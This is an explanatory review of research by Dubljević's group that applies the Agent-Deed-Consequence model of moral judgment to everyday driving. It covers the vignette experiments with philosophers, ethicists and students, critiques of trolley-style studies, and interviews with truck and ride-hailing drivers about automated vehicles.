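# Moral judgment of everyday driving: studies using the Agent-Deed-Consequence model

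## The model and how it is turned into driving scenarios

Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, leads a research group that studies how people judge drivers' conduct in ordinary driving rather than emergencies. In *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025), an NC State press release about one of the group's experiments, he gives the examples of going five miles over the speed limit and making a rolling stop, which means slowing down at a stop sign without halting. He observes that few people set out to hurt anyone on the road, and that accidents often grow out of small decisions like these. The group wants to measure how people judge such decisions and hopes engineers can use the results in automated vehicles (AVs), which perform all driving tasks themselves in at least some conditions.

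Dubljević's main co-authors in this work are Dario Cecchini, Michael Pflanzer and Sam Cacace. When the release appeared, Cecchini was a postdoctoral researcher and Pflanzer a doctoral student at NC State. Cacace is a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. In their experiments, participants read short stories about drivers and judge how acceptable the driver's conduct was. The stories vary in three respects, which the group took from a general theory of moral judgment called the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model.

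### Three quick evaluations

The model is older than the traffic research. Dubljević and Racine (2014), in *The ADC of moral judgment*, set out to explain how people reach moral verdicts within moments and without conscious reasoning. They argue that people use "attribute substitution", a mental shortcut in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead. On this account, rather than working out directly how much praise or blame somebody deserves, people assess whether the person is virtuous or vicious, whether the act was right or wrong, and whether things turned out well or badly. They do this unconsciously and combine the results into a single intuitive judgment.

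Each of the three evaluations corresponds to a major theory in moral philosophy. Virtue ethics concerns the character and intentions of the person acting, deontology concerns whether duty requires or forbids the act itself, and consequentialism, whose best-known form is utilitarianism, concerns the harms and benefits that follow. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) argue that each theory appeals to people because it captures one part of how they make moral judgments, but has problems when its defenders treat that part as the whole. For example, most people say that lying is wrong but accept lying to a killer who asks where his intended victims are.

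In the model's notation, A, D and C stand for agent, deed and consequence, a plus or minus sign marks each as good or bad, and MJ stands for the resulting moral judgment. The formula [A+] [D−] [C+] = [MJ+] describes a case in which a good person does something wrong, the outcome is good, and observers approve overall.

The prediction is easy when the three components agree. People will approve if a brave fireman (A+) runs into a burning house to rescue an old woman (D+) and both come out unhurt (C+). They will condemn a drug dealer (A−) who attacks a child (D−) if the child dies (C−). Prediction is harder when the components conflict. Dubljević and colleagues suggest that observers will tend to excuse a bad outcome if both the person and the act were good, and to forgive an unsavoury character if the act was dutiful and the outcome good. NC State gives the driving example of someone who runs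 a red light to get out of the way of a speeding ambulance, and so avoids a collision with it.

The model does not specify in advance how much each component counts in such cases, and according to the group's own 2023 paper on traffic, the interplay is still unclear. The model does firmly predict that changing one component from bad to good, while the other two stay the same, makes the situation more acceptable. This is a modest prediction, since hardly anyone would expect observers to think better of a driver for being cruel or for crashing. The more interesting questions are therefore how large each effect is and whether one component changes the effect of another.

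### The first tests, outside traffic

Dubljević and colleagues ran the first direct tests of the model in 2018, using two stories unrelated to driving. They had drafted seven, but only two passed expert review, trial interviews and a pretest with philosophers. In the first, which they classed as low-stakes, a doctor tells a man that he may have syphilis. The man has been either loyal or unfaithful to his wife (A), he tells her the truth about the suspected diagnosis or lies (D), and either he turns out to be healthy or he is ill and his wife shows first symptoms (C). In the high-stakes story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect the passengers or to keep the jewels (A), he or she calms the thief or cripples him (D), and everyone else on board lives or dies (C).

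The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the first experiment, 525 people each rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people each rated only one version of each story, so their ratings could not come from comparing versions. The table shows how many points the good form of each component added to the rating, on a scale from 1 to 10.

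| Story and design | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis, all eight versions per person | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Syphilis, one version per person | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Airplane, one version per person | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |

All nine effects were statistically significant. In the syphilis story the deed mattered most and the outcome least, while in the airplane story the outcome mattered most. There was only one story at each level of stakes, and the two differ in many other ways, so these results don't establish that rules dominate when little is at risk and outcomes dominate when lives are. Dubljević and colleagues acknowledge that the stories themselves may account for some of the differences they found in how the components interact. The label "low-stakes" also understates the risk in the syphilis story, where the disease is described as potentially life-threatening,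 though curable.

The effects of the components also depended on one another. In the syphilis story, honesty earned the man more credit if he had also been a loyal husband. Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023) found in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* that good intentions and good results similarly strengthened the effect of a good deed. When the deed was bad, however, neither appeared to change the judgment. This fits poorly with another of the group's examples, in which observers excuse a brave fireman for attacking a drug dealer to save a child.

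### Why the group left the trolley problem

Before researchers applied the Agent-Deed-Consequence model to driving, research on the morality of automated driving mostly borrowed its cases from the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, applied the idea to driverless cars. Visitors to a website chose whether a car that could not avoid a fatal crash should swerve or stay on course, and so who would die. By publication, the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from around the world. People tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

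Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, credit the Moral Machine experiment with a simple, repeatable design that could gather a lot of data. They first object that a choice between two options can only set rules against outcomes, which leaves out the character and intentions of the person acting. Other research in moral psychology has found that these matter a good deal. The Moral Machine did vary the gender, social status and physical fitness, among other features, of the people in the car's path. But these features are not evidence of anyone's moral character, and Cecchini and colleagues think they probably bring out participants' prejudices.

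Their second complaint concerns ecological validity, the degree to which the results of an experiment carry over to real situations. Following earlier critics of trolley studies, they distinguish three ways in which an experiment can be realistic:

- Experimental realism means that participants take the task seriously. Some people find trolley cases funny.
- Psychological realism means that the task sets off the same mental processes as a moral situation in real life. Someone deciding with a click whether an old woman or an infant dies is unlikely to feel what the real event would make them feel.
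- Mundane realism means that the situation resembles things that happen to people. Very few drivers ever have to choose whom to kill.

Several research teams had already moved trolley-like cases into virtual reality, where participants steer a simulated car towards one obstacle or another. Cecchini and colleagues accept that this helps with the first two kinds of realism, but it doesn't help with the third as long as the driver is still choosing between lives.

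The criticism about realism is persuasive. The point about character is more a reason to ask another question than a refutation, because people in the Moral Machine judged what a vehicle should do, whereas participants in the ADC experiments judge how acceptable a human driver's behaviour was. Cecchini and colleagues say their most significant limitation is that participants only observe. A driving simulator records people's own decisions at the wheel, which may differ from what they approve of in others.

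They also give three reasons for studying everyday traffic in its own right, the first two from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. The first is specificity, because a vehicle has to know how to act in particular circumstances, with something like a human driver's feel for context. The second is scale, because general policies govern how AVs drive, so a choice that looks trivial at one intersection is repeated at many others. The third, which Cecchini and colleagues call the challenge of flow, is that dramatic situations on the road usually begin with mundane bad decisions. A system trained only on emergencies would miss early signs of trouble, such as a car that keeps changing lanes without signalling. Dubljević makes the same point in NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* with the example of a driver who goes 20 miles over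 the limit, runs a red light, and then has to swerve into traffic or collide with something.

### Agent, deed and consequence on the road

The 2023 paper by Cecchini and colleagues applies the model to traffic, which is easy for two of its three components, the deed and the consequence. A deed is good if it complies with a traffic rule and bad if it does not. A consequence is good if the vehicle reaches its destination without an accident and bad if there is a collision. In low-stakes scenarios, the collision puts nobody's life at risk.

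The agent's character is the hardest part of the model to turn into a driving scenario. Cecchini and colleagues argue that people on the road should be judged only as drivers, passengers or pedestrians, not by their private lives, occupation or gender. They therefore look for virtues and vices that show in driving: careful or negligent, kind or rude, responsible or irresponsible, benevolent or malicious. They also discuss how a vehicle might detect such cues from other cars. Because their stories are low-stakes, they expected agent and deed to outweigh consequence, as in the syphilis experiments.

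The researchers wrote six basic stories, or scenarios, and made eight vignettes from each, one for every combination of good or bad agent, deed and consequence. In every vignette, the driver first shows some virtue or vice, then keeps or breaks a rule, and then arrives safely or crashes. In the paper's worked example, a car approaches an intersection with a stop sign. The driver tends either to help or to harm others on the road, and the story then continues in one of four ways, depending on the deed and the consequence.

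| Deed and consequence | What happens |
|---|---|
| D+, C+ | The car stops at the sign, avoids a truck on the crossing road, and the driver gets to work on time. |
| D−, C+ | The car fails to stop, but nothing hits it and the driver gets to work on time. |
| D+, C− | The car stops at the sign, but an oncoming truck swerves into the wrong lane and hits it. |
| D−, C− | The car fails to stop and collides with a truck on the crossing road. |

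Combined with the two kinds of driver, these make eight vignettes. The example also shows how hard it is to change one component without changing the others. The bad driver misses the stop sign through negligence, while the good driver, in the version with a safe arrival, misses it because an animal suddenly forces the car to swerve. Observers who judge the good driver less harshly may be responding to the driver's character, or they may think nobody is to blame for an animal in the road.

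The group built the scenarios as computer animations that it could show as ordinary videos on a desktop computer, on a surrounding 360-degree screen or in a virtual-reality headset. Over a year, 125 people took part in a pilot: 80 undergraduates, 17 graduate students, 16 professional academics and 12 high school students. Each watched eighteen clips, and the researchers used their comments to fix anything unclear. The paper proposes a method and reports no test of the model.

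Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The scenarios always present information in the same order, although on a real road it may arrive all at once. The design gives the components roughly equal weight, although people may well judge ignoring a red light to be worse than ignoring a stop sign. Viewers also see how the trip ends, whereas a vehicle has to act on risk before anyone knows the outcome.

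### The stories and scales used in the experiments

Most of the later research uses two stories. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) introduced them as written vignettes, and *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reused them with slight changes, as both text and video.

In the Intersection scenario, a caring or abusive parent is rushing to get a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent either stops or accelerates to beat the red light. Then either the child arrives on time, or the car is in a minor collision and the child misses school. In the Pet scenario, a man who has been either compassionate or resentful towards a stray dog is driving his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. He either obeys the traffic rules or ignores a stop sign, and then either delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

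These stories depart from the 2023 paper's principle that people should be judged as drivers. Abusing a child or hating a stray dog is a much broader vice than weaving through traffic, and far more shocking. Cecchini and colleagues recognise in the 2026 paper that such strong cues may have inflated the influence of character compared with rules and outcomes. The bad deed in the Intersection scenario, by contrast, is too mild. Whether speeding up at a yellow light breaks any rule can depend on the local traffic code.

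The 2026 study used three more scenarios. In one, a cow crosses the street while a man is driving his pregnant wife to the hospital. In another, a driver has to yield to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. In the last, a fire marshal deals with a riot.

Dubljević explains the research using two small offences, rolling through a stop sign and driving five miles over the limit. The rolling stop resembles the Pet scenario, in which the driver ignores a stop sign altogether. Neither of the main stories has a similar counterpart to slight speeding. The closest cases are the parent who accelerates at the yellow light and, in motive only, the husband on his way to the hospital, who has a very good reason to hurry. Applying the findings to slight speeding or rolling stops therefore requires an inference that the experiments do not test.

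After each vignette, participants rate how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely), a format used since the 2018 experiments. They rate it once for themselves and once for society, because people sometimes hold different expectations for the two. Where the answers are nearly the same, as they were in 2018 and among the philosophers in 2025, the researchers average them into one score. The 2023 paper described a plan for four different ratings, one for the situation overall and one each on whether the protagonist, the action and the outcome could be described as bad. The last three would have shown whether viewers considered a given deed bad, which matters for an offence as slight as hurrying through a yellow light.

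Participants also complete a moral-preference scale, the Preference for Precepts Implied in Moral Theories (PPIMT), which asks what matters to them when they think about right and wrong. They rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 7. The philosophers in 2025 and the professional ethicists in the 2026 paper answered an 11-item version. Four of its items, on the intentions, aims, motives and interests of the people involved, represent virtue ethics; four, on obligations, rules, norms and duties, represent deontology; and three, on happiness or suffering, pleasure or pain, and whether somebody ends up better or worse off, represent consequentialism.

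The scale began in 2018 with 15 items, five for each theory. The student experiment in the 2026 paper seems to have used that longer form, since its rule for discarding incomplete answers is based on 15 items. When Dubljević and colleagues tested the original scale on philosophers, scores for each theory correlated moderately with how strongly respondents identified as followers of it, at 0.40 for virtue ethics and 0.48 for each of the other two. A high score on the deontology items means that someone cares about rules and duties, which is not quite the same as being a deontologist, and a person can score high on all three sets.

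## Experiments with philosophers, ethicists and students

The group has tested the Agent-Deed-Consequence model on traffic in three experiments. Pflanzer and colleagues published the first in June 2025, with philosophers who read the Intersection and Pet stories. Cecchini and colleagues published two more in September 2026. In one, professional ethicists either read these stories or watched them as video clips. In the other, students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. Good character raised a driver's ratings in all three experiments. The effects of obeying the traffic rule and of arriving safely varied much more, and the ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule higher than those who obeyed it.

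### Philosophers reading written stories

Pflanzer and colleagues recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy through the mailing list PHILOS-L and philosophy departments in the United States and Canada. They chose philosophers because they expected this group to hold definite views about moral theories, which would make it easier to see whether those views affect judgments about driving. Of the 390 people who began the survey, 306 finished it. The researchers removed 32 who had given the same answer to every question in a set, which left 274. Each participant read one version of each story.

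As the researchers had predicted, the deed mattered most, then the agent, then the consequence. Keeping the rule added 2.73 points to a driver's rating, and arriving safely added 1.08. Pflanzer and colleagues don't report the figure for the agent's character, but it works out to about 2.07 from their test statistics.

The components also affected one another. These are the average ratings for each combination of driver and deed:

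| Driver | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.87 | 4.67 | 1.80 |
| Good | 4.59 | 7.77 | 3.18 |

Keeping the rule raised a good driver's rating by about 3.2 points and a bad driver's by about 1.8. A bad driver who kept the rule received about the same rating as a good driver who broke it, both below the middle of the scale. A safe arrival also raised a good driver's rating more, by about 2.1 points compared with about 0.8 for a bad driver.

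Most of the support for the model in this experiment comes from one story, Intersection, which is about a parent at a yellow light. Pflanzer and colleagues had written two stories to show that the model's predictions hold in different situations. When they analysed the stories separately, the three components and the participants' moral preferences together accounted for about 49% of the variation in ratings of the Intersection story, but about 8% for the Pet story, which is no better than chance for an analysis with so many terms. They concluded that the Pet story may not have conveyed the differences in character, conduct and outcome effectively, and they dropped it from their later tests.

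In the Intersection story alone, the deed did not clearly matter more than the agent's character. The deed had a slightly stronger test result, but character accounted for slightly more of the variation.

### Ethicists, in text and on video

For the first of the 2026 experiments, Cecchini and colleagues wrote to nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a prominent bioethics journal. About half received the stories as text and half as desktop video clips, and again each person judged one version of each story. The researchers excluded 339 (43%) of the 796 people who took part: 208 left too much of a questionnaire unfinished, 96 gave answers that hardly varied, and a bot-detection system flagged 35. That left 231 people in the text group and 226 in the video group.

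This is a lot of data to lose, although the 2025 survey also lost 30% of the people who began it. The losses were similar in the two formats (44% for text and 41% for video), so they probably don't explain why the formats gave different results. But they make it less certain that the remaining participants are typical of ethicists.

The driver's character had the most influence on judgments in the video version, where good drivers scored 3.72 points higher than bad ones, compared with 1.06 points in text. Most of the extra gap came from harsher judgments of the bad driver, whose average was 3.95 in text and 2.25 on video. The outcome mattered much more in text, where a safe arrival added 1.97 points, than on video, where it added 0.13 points, not significantly different from zero.

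The deed produced the strangest result. On video, keeping the rule raised the average rating by 1.66 points, as the model predicts. In text it lowered the rating by 1.37, where drivers who kept the rule averaged 3.79 and drivers who broke it averaged 5.17. Both effects are far too large to be chance. Because the two groups of ethicists responded in opposite directions, the effects nearly cancel out, at 0.14 points, when averaged over the two formats. That average makes it look as if the ethicists didn't care about traffic rules.

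The reversal also contradicts the 2025 experiment, in which philosophers reading almost the same text had favoured rule-keeping by 2.73 points. Cecchini and colleagues had not expected this and say that they have no compelling explanation. They offer some possibilities:

- The written versions may have drawn less attention to the offence than to the driver's character and the outcome.
- Readers may have regarded the offence as a minor breach of convention, or as justified in the circumstances.
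- Text leaves more to the imagination, so some readers may have pictured a situation in which breaking the rule was reasonable.

The experiment can't distinguish between these. But if readers had merely overlooked the offence or thought it trivial, the difference should have shrunk towards zero. It changed direction instead, so they must have thought keeping the rule was the worse choice, perhaps because a child was late for school or a cat needed a vet. However, the philosophers in 2025 read about the same child and cat. Slightly different wording and a different set of academics don't obviously explain a swing of about four points on a 10-point scale. Until somebody repeats the experiment, it is unclear how experts judge rule-breaking in these written stories.

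### Students in front of a 360-degree screen

The second 2026 experiment took place in a room with eight projectors that surrounds the audience with images and sound. The participants were students at a large public university who had no formal background in moral philosophy. They came in groups of up to 25, for course credit, and entered their ratings on tablets. Each student watched 15 clips, three from each of five scenarios. This was the first time in the traffic research that one person judged several versions of the same story. Of 206 students, the researchers excluded 34 for incomplete answers and 26 for answers that hardly varied, leaving 146.

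All three components had the predicted effect. When the students rated what was acceptable to them personally, good character added 3.27 points, keeping the rule added 0.88 and arriving safely added 0.73. When they rated what was acceptable for society, the increases were 2.83, 0.90 and 0.83. Cecchini and colleagues analysed the two sets of ratings separately because the students, unlike the philosophers and ethicists, gave noticeably different answers to the two questions, averaging 5.69 for themselves and 5.18 for society.

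They also left out two of the eight possible combinations, the one in which everything is good and the one in which everything is bad. Of the three remaining combinations in which the driver follows the rule, one has a good driver and one ends safely. Of the three in which the driver breaks it, two have a good driver and two end safely. Any two of the components are therefore correlated at −1/3, so a clip with a good deed is more likely than one with a bad deed to have a bad driver and a bad ending.

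A statistical model that includes all three components at once can correct for this, and the effects above come from such a model. A plain comparison of average ratings does not correct for it. If A, D and C are the true effects of the three components in points, and they simply add up, then comparing the rule-keeping clips with the rule-breaking clips gives:

D − A/3 − C/3

For the students' personal ratings, this gives 0.88 − 1.09 − 0.24, or about −0.45, so students who prefer rule-keeping by almost a point would appear to prefer rule-breaking by nearly half a point.

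This imbalance may explain an odd result. Cecchini and colleagues report that the students they classed as deontologists, who should care most about rules, rated the rule-breaking clips higher than the rule-following ones, by 0.39 points personally and 0.22 for society. They analyzed the six combinations as six kinds of clip, without separate terms for agent, deed and consequence, and don't mention correcting for the imbalance. If they made no correction, deontologists who judged like the average student would have produced a figure close to the reported −0.39. The formula fits the other groups less well. It gives about 2.7 points for character, compared with the reported 1.30 among virtue ethicists, and −0.65 for outcome, compared with −0.09 among consequentialists. The imbalance may be only part of the explanation, but it is reason enough not to conclude that deontologists approve of running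 stop signs.

### Why the effects differ

The table shows how many points the good form of each component added in each experiment. A negative number means the bad form received the higher rating.

| Sample | Format | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 274 philosophers (Pflanzer and colleagues) | Text | about 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
| 231 ethicists (Cecchini and colleagues) | Text | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
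| 226 ethicists (same paper) | Desktop video | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| 146 students (same paper), personal rating | 360-degree video | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| The same students, rating for society | 360-degree video | 2.83 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The traffic results don't support the possibility, raised by the syphilis experiments of 2018, that rules matter most to people when little is at stake. The deed had the largest effect only among the philosophers in 2025. Among the ethicists who read the stories, the outcome had the largest effect, although nobody's life was at risk.

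Cecchini and colleagues see an encouraging trend of results moving closer to the model's predictions as the experiments become more realistic, but this trend is hard to see in the table. The philosophers' ratings of written stories fit all three predictions, while the ethicists' ratings of videos fit only two. The students' ratings fit all three again, but their experiment also had different participants and more scenarios, and each person saw many more clips. Only the comparison between the two groups of ethicists changes the format while keeping the rest much the same.

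Earlier research on traffic dilemmas gave little reason to expect such a large effect of format. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, asked people driving a simulated car which of two obstacles, such as a child and an elderly person, they would spare. Some saw a realistic road through a virtual-reality headset and others saw it on an ordinary screen, and everyone also did a version with text in place of the scene. Their choices were much the same across formats. The main exception, found in one of the two experiments, was that participants were more willing to spare elderly people when they saw them than when they read a description.

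One plausible reason for the contrast is that every format Sütfeld and colleagues used conveyed the same simple fact of who was in which lane, whereas the video in the traffic stories can change how strongly a viewer feels about the driver. Cecchini and colleagues were surprised that a visible collision had so little effect, and they suggest that the opening scenes of cruelty to a child or a dog may have made viewers overlook it. This fits their warning that such strong cues may have inflated the effect of character.

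The wording of the question adds to this problem, because participants rate how acceptable "what the man did in the situation" was, taking everything in the story into account. An abusive parent has done something much worse than speed up at a yellow light, so a low rating may reflect the abuse and have little to do with the driving. Cecchini and colleagues propose using subtler cues in future studies, such as driving style or the reason for the trip. The present results show that people react strongly to cruelty, but they are weak evidence about how much people care whether a driver is courteous or impatient.

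### Do followers of different moral theories agree?

The 2025 experiment attracted attention mainly because it found no significant sign that philosophers' judgments differed by school in the way one would expect, with deontologists giving more weight to rules, consequentialists to outcomes and virtue ethicists to character. Pflanzer and colleagues wrote of a "potential universal core" in moral judgments about traffic. In NC State's press release, Dubljević went further, saying that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions" and that the findings could therefore be generalised. Neither 2026 experiment found that moral preferences significantly changed the effects of the components either.

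But the 2025 experiment was not well suited to finding such a difference. The researchers used a computer to group the participants by their answers on the moral-preference scale, which put 159 people in the virtue ethics group, 78 in the utilitarian group and only 37 in the deontology group. Since each person read one version of each story, only about 18 deontologists would have judged a driver who stopped at the yellow light, and about 18 a driver who sped up. With so few people, only a very large difference would show up reliably.

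The groups did not match the three schools very well, either. The virtue ethics group agreed strongly with nearly every item. It scored higher on the deontology items than the deontology group did (5.47 against 5.15), and higher on the consequentialist items than the utilitarian group (5.93 against 5.53). So more than half of the sample thought that intentions, rules and outcomes are all important, and it isn't surprising that their judgments resembled everyone else's.

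The scale's reliability, a measure of how consistently people answer related items, was 0.635 in this sample. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. If the figure covers all 11 items, that partly explains why it is low, because the items measure three different things. Still, any error in sorting people into groups makes real differences between the groups harder to detect.

The ethicists provide a better test, with 149 deontologists, 146 virtue ethicists and 142 consequentialists. Each of the three sets of items was internally consistent, but the answers as a whole fitted the intended three-part structure only moderately well. Cecchini and colleagues assigned people to the theory on which they scored highest relative to the other participants. This tends to produce groups of similar size, but a "deontologist" is then someone who cares about rules unusually strongly for an ethicist, and who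 may care about harm as much as about rules.

The students provide the most direct evidence of agreement. An ordinary significance test for differences between the moral groups fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.071). Cecchini and colleagues therefore also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data. Values between one third and three count as inconclusive. The factor was about 63 in favour of the model in which all three groups respond to the clips in the same way, which is strong support. However, the test covers all six kinds of clip together, so it could miss a single difference, such as deontologists giving somewhat more weight to rules. The students had also never studied moral philosophy, so the result provides little evidence about whether committed followers of rival theories agree.

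Members of the same group can reach different conclusions even if the groups weigh the components alike. Pflanzer and colleagues observed more variation within the groups than between them, so philosophers of the same school often disagreed. The two samples of experts who read the stories also disagreed about whether breaking the rule made the driver's conduct better or worse, a bigger difference than any the researchers found between schools.

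The agreement may also be limited to low-stakes situations. In a 2018 study by Dubljević and colleagues, moral preferences did partly change how much character and outcome counted in the story of the hijacked plane. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that ethicists may agree about ordinary traffic because it involves no dramatic conflict between principles, and they leave open whether ethicists would also agree when the stakes are higher.

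### Who took part

All three samples are narrow. The philosophers answered in English, most of them were in North America, and two thirds were men. The ethicists had all submitted work to the same bioethics journal, and about one in five of those invited took part. The students came from one university. In 2025 Dubljević told NC State that the next step was testing broader populations in several languages. The student sample extended the research beyond experts, but Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that their participants still came mainly from rich, educated, Western societies, and that attitudes to traffic rules may differ elsewhere.

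They also recommend that future studies ask participants whether they have a driving licence, how often they drive and how well they know the local rules. The 2026 experiments did not account for these factors, which could easily affect how someone judges a parent who speeds up at a yellow light.

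## Interviews with truck and ride-hailing drivers

Several years before the group published its traffic experiments, Dubljević and other colleagues conducted nine interviews, four with truck drivers and five with drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles* (Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) reports on these interviews, which took place from December 2019 to March 2020.

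This study does not test the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. The interviewers began by asking drivers about morally difficult situations on the road and split-second decisions that had prevented a crash, but the published results mainly concern the drivers' attitudes to automation and their own work. First-hand accounts of such decisions would have complemented the experiments, in which people only judge somebody else's driving.

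### How the interviews worked

The researchers recruited the drivers through flyers and gave each a $60 gift card. All had at least two years of paid driving experience. Dubljević or undergraduates he had trained conducted the interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The interviewers had ten set questions but could ask others as the conversation developed. After the opening questions about driving decisions, they asked what the driver thought of self-driving technology, whether it was fair, how soon it might arrive, and whether the driver had career plans in case it came early. They ended by asking whether the driver liked the job and felt connected to other people through it.

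The researchers read the transcripts, drew up a set of themes, labelled the passages where each theme occurred (a step called coding), compared the drivers and interpreted the overall pattern. Sean Douglas developed the first codes, and Dubljević checked whether the passages allowed a different interpretation. They report 95.45% agreement. Dubljević seems to have reviewed codes that Douglas had already assigned, and two people coding independently would probably have agreed less often.

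The truck drivers were three men and a woman. The ride-hailing drivers were all men and typically younger. Most of the ride-hailing drivers were students supplementing their income, according to the preprint, *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2021), whose subtitle refers to "professional and semi-professional drivers". The journal version omits the detail about students and has only "professional drivers" in its subtitle. The difference matters because a student who loses a part-time job is in a very different position from a trucker who loses a career.

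### Why ask drivers?

Dubljević and colleagues call drivers "ground-level experts", in contrast to "high-level experts" such as engineers, ethicists and officials. They argue that drivers know things about the road that other experts don't because they spend so much time on it. They say truck drivers cover about 100,000 km a year, ride-hailing drivers up to 80,000 km and ordinary motorists 12,500 km. The figures for truckers and motorists are the same as those Morton, Richards and colleagues (2019) gave for Britain in *Questioning the social and ethical implications of autonomous vehicle technologies*, so they may not describe these American drivers very accurately.

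The researchers also distinguish micro-ethics, which concerns how small numbers of individuals treat one another, from macro-ethics, which concerns whole systems, such as how a society distributes jobs, opportunities and risks. Trolley problems and the yellow-light decisions in the group's experiments both belong to micro-ethics. The interviews touch on both kinds, but the case for consulting drivers is mainly about macro-ethics.

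That case draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. He called this situation the original position, and the lack of knowledge a veil of ignorance. Somebody who might turn out to be a truck driver would want rules that treat truck drivers fairly. Once people have chosen general principles, they need facts about society to turn them into policies. Dubljević and colleagues think drivers' experience belongs among those facts. They want policymakers to take drivers' views seriously, but they don't propose that drivers should decide policy.

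This is a good reason to consult drivers, but it doesn't show how much weight their interests should have. Somebody behind the veil might also turn out to be a blind person who can't drive, or a pedestrian who would have been safe had the vehicle been an AV. The researchers accept that other groups matter too and call for similar studies of pedestrians, public transport users and people with limited mobility.

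### What the drivers said

Safety came up in every interview, 17 times among the truck drivers and 18 times among the ride-hailing drivers. Bad weather came up seven times among the truck drivers and only once among the ride-hailing drivers. David, a truck driver (all names are fictitious), could imagine AVs in Texas or Nebraska within 10 to 15 years, but not in the whiteouts of Colorado or Wyoming. Christina, another truck driver, asked what a computer would do if the truck ahead blew a tyre and scattered debris over the road. She thought introducing the technology would be wrong because it would endanger people, and she wanted to know who would be held responsible for its mistakes.

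Both groups worried about pedestrians. Anthony, a truck driver, expected automation to come first on interstate highways, where nobody is on foot. He believed a vehicle could detect a person in the street but was less sure how the vehicle would respond. Allen, a ride-hailing driver, had seen people run in front of his car and thought they might not realise a car was driving itself. He suspected that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was testing in Scottsdale, Arizona, rather than elsewhere because the streets form a grid and the heat keeps people indoors. He expected a city like Boston to be much harder for driverless cars.

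The ride-hailing drivers talked more about the loss of human contact. Passengers ask them for lunch recommendations, and Dan said many people use Uber as a therapist. Charley thought riding with a machine would be more "soul-crushing" than riding with someone who at least tries to look friendly. A human driver can also step in or call the police if one passenger threatens another.

The truck drivers worried more about their own and other truckers' livelihoods. They also resented not being consulted. David complained about people who make rules for truckers without ever having been in a truck. All four truckers were frustrated by recent regulations on electronic logbooks, which record drivers' hours.

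Dubljević and colleagues describe the truck drivers as much more sceptical of AVs overall than the ride-hailing drivers, but opinions varied within both groups. Bill, a truck driver, thought automation would create more opportunities than it removed for people who kept up with it. Among the ride-hailing drivers, Bob couldn't wait for fully autonomous cars, while Dan thought they would make people lazy and dependent.

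### Five claims from other experts

Dubljević and colleagues compared the drivers' views with five claims from *The Potential Implications of Autonomous Vehicles in and around the Workplace* (Pettigrew, Fritschi and Norman, 2018). Pettigrew and colleagues had interviewed 43 people from governments, trade unions, technology firms, insurers, universities and other institutions, 33 of them in Australia. The table gives Dubljević and colleagues' verdict on each claim.

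| Claim | Verdict | What the drivers said |
|---|---|---|
| AVs will inevitably have a big effect on transport. | Confirmed | All agreed except Christina, who hoped they would never come. |
| Employers should be open with workers about changes and options. | Confirmed | All agreed, but it mattered more to the truck drivers. |
| Retraining is manageable because there will be a decade or more to prepare. | Undecided | Two truck drivers agreed and two did not. The ride-hailing drivers cared less. |
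| Government, business and drivers share responsibility for dealing with the effects. | Undecided | Opinions varied without a clear pattern. |
| If driving jobs are unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy, their loss could be a good thing, as long as other work is available. | Disconfirmed | Nobody agreed. All said they enjoyed driving and found it positive overall. |

"Confirmed" is too strong for the first claim. Most of the drivers interviewed shared the experts' expectation, but their agreement is not evidence that the expectation is correct. The second claim is a view about what employers owe their workers, so the drivers could endorse it but not confirm it as one confirms a prediction.

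The last verdict is the one clear disagreement between drivers and institutional experts. But Pettigrew and colleagues attribute the experts' view to only some of their interviewees, and not all of these were dismissive of drivers. One complained that truckers do dangerous work for everyone else's benefit and get too little support. Drivers who like their jobs cast doubt on the idea that the work is unsatisfying, but they don't show that it is healthy. Also, people who hated driving may have quit before reaching the two years of experience the study required.

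Allen's view was also more mixed than the verdict suggests. He considered ride-hailing a great job for a college student, but said doing it full-time at an older age would be an "unimaginable hell". This seems close to the experts' opinion of the job as a career.

A similar problem affects the statement that none of the nine had thought seriously about changing careers. Dubljević and colleagues quote Bob in the preprint as saying he "definitely" had plans outside driving if it became obsolete early. Students are presumably already preparing for another career.

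### What nine interviews can show

The researchers defend their sample size by appealing to saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. They cite earlier research showing that six interviews usually reach 80% saturation. This argument works best for people in similar circumstances, but the study interviewed two groups with different jobs, ages and reasons for driving, each with fewer than six members. The groups also differed in how often they mentioned weather, which suggests that interviews with one are a poor substitute for interviews with the other.

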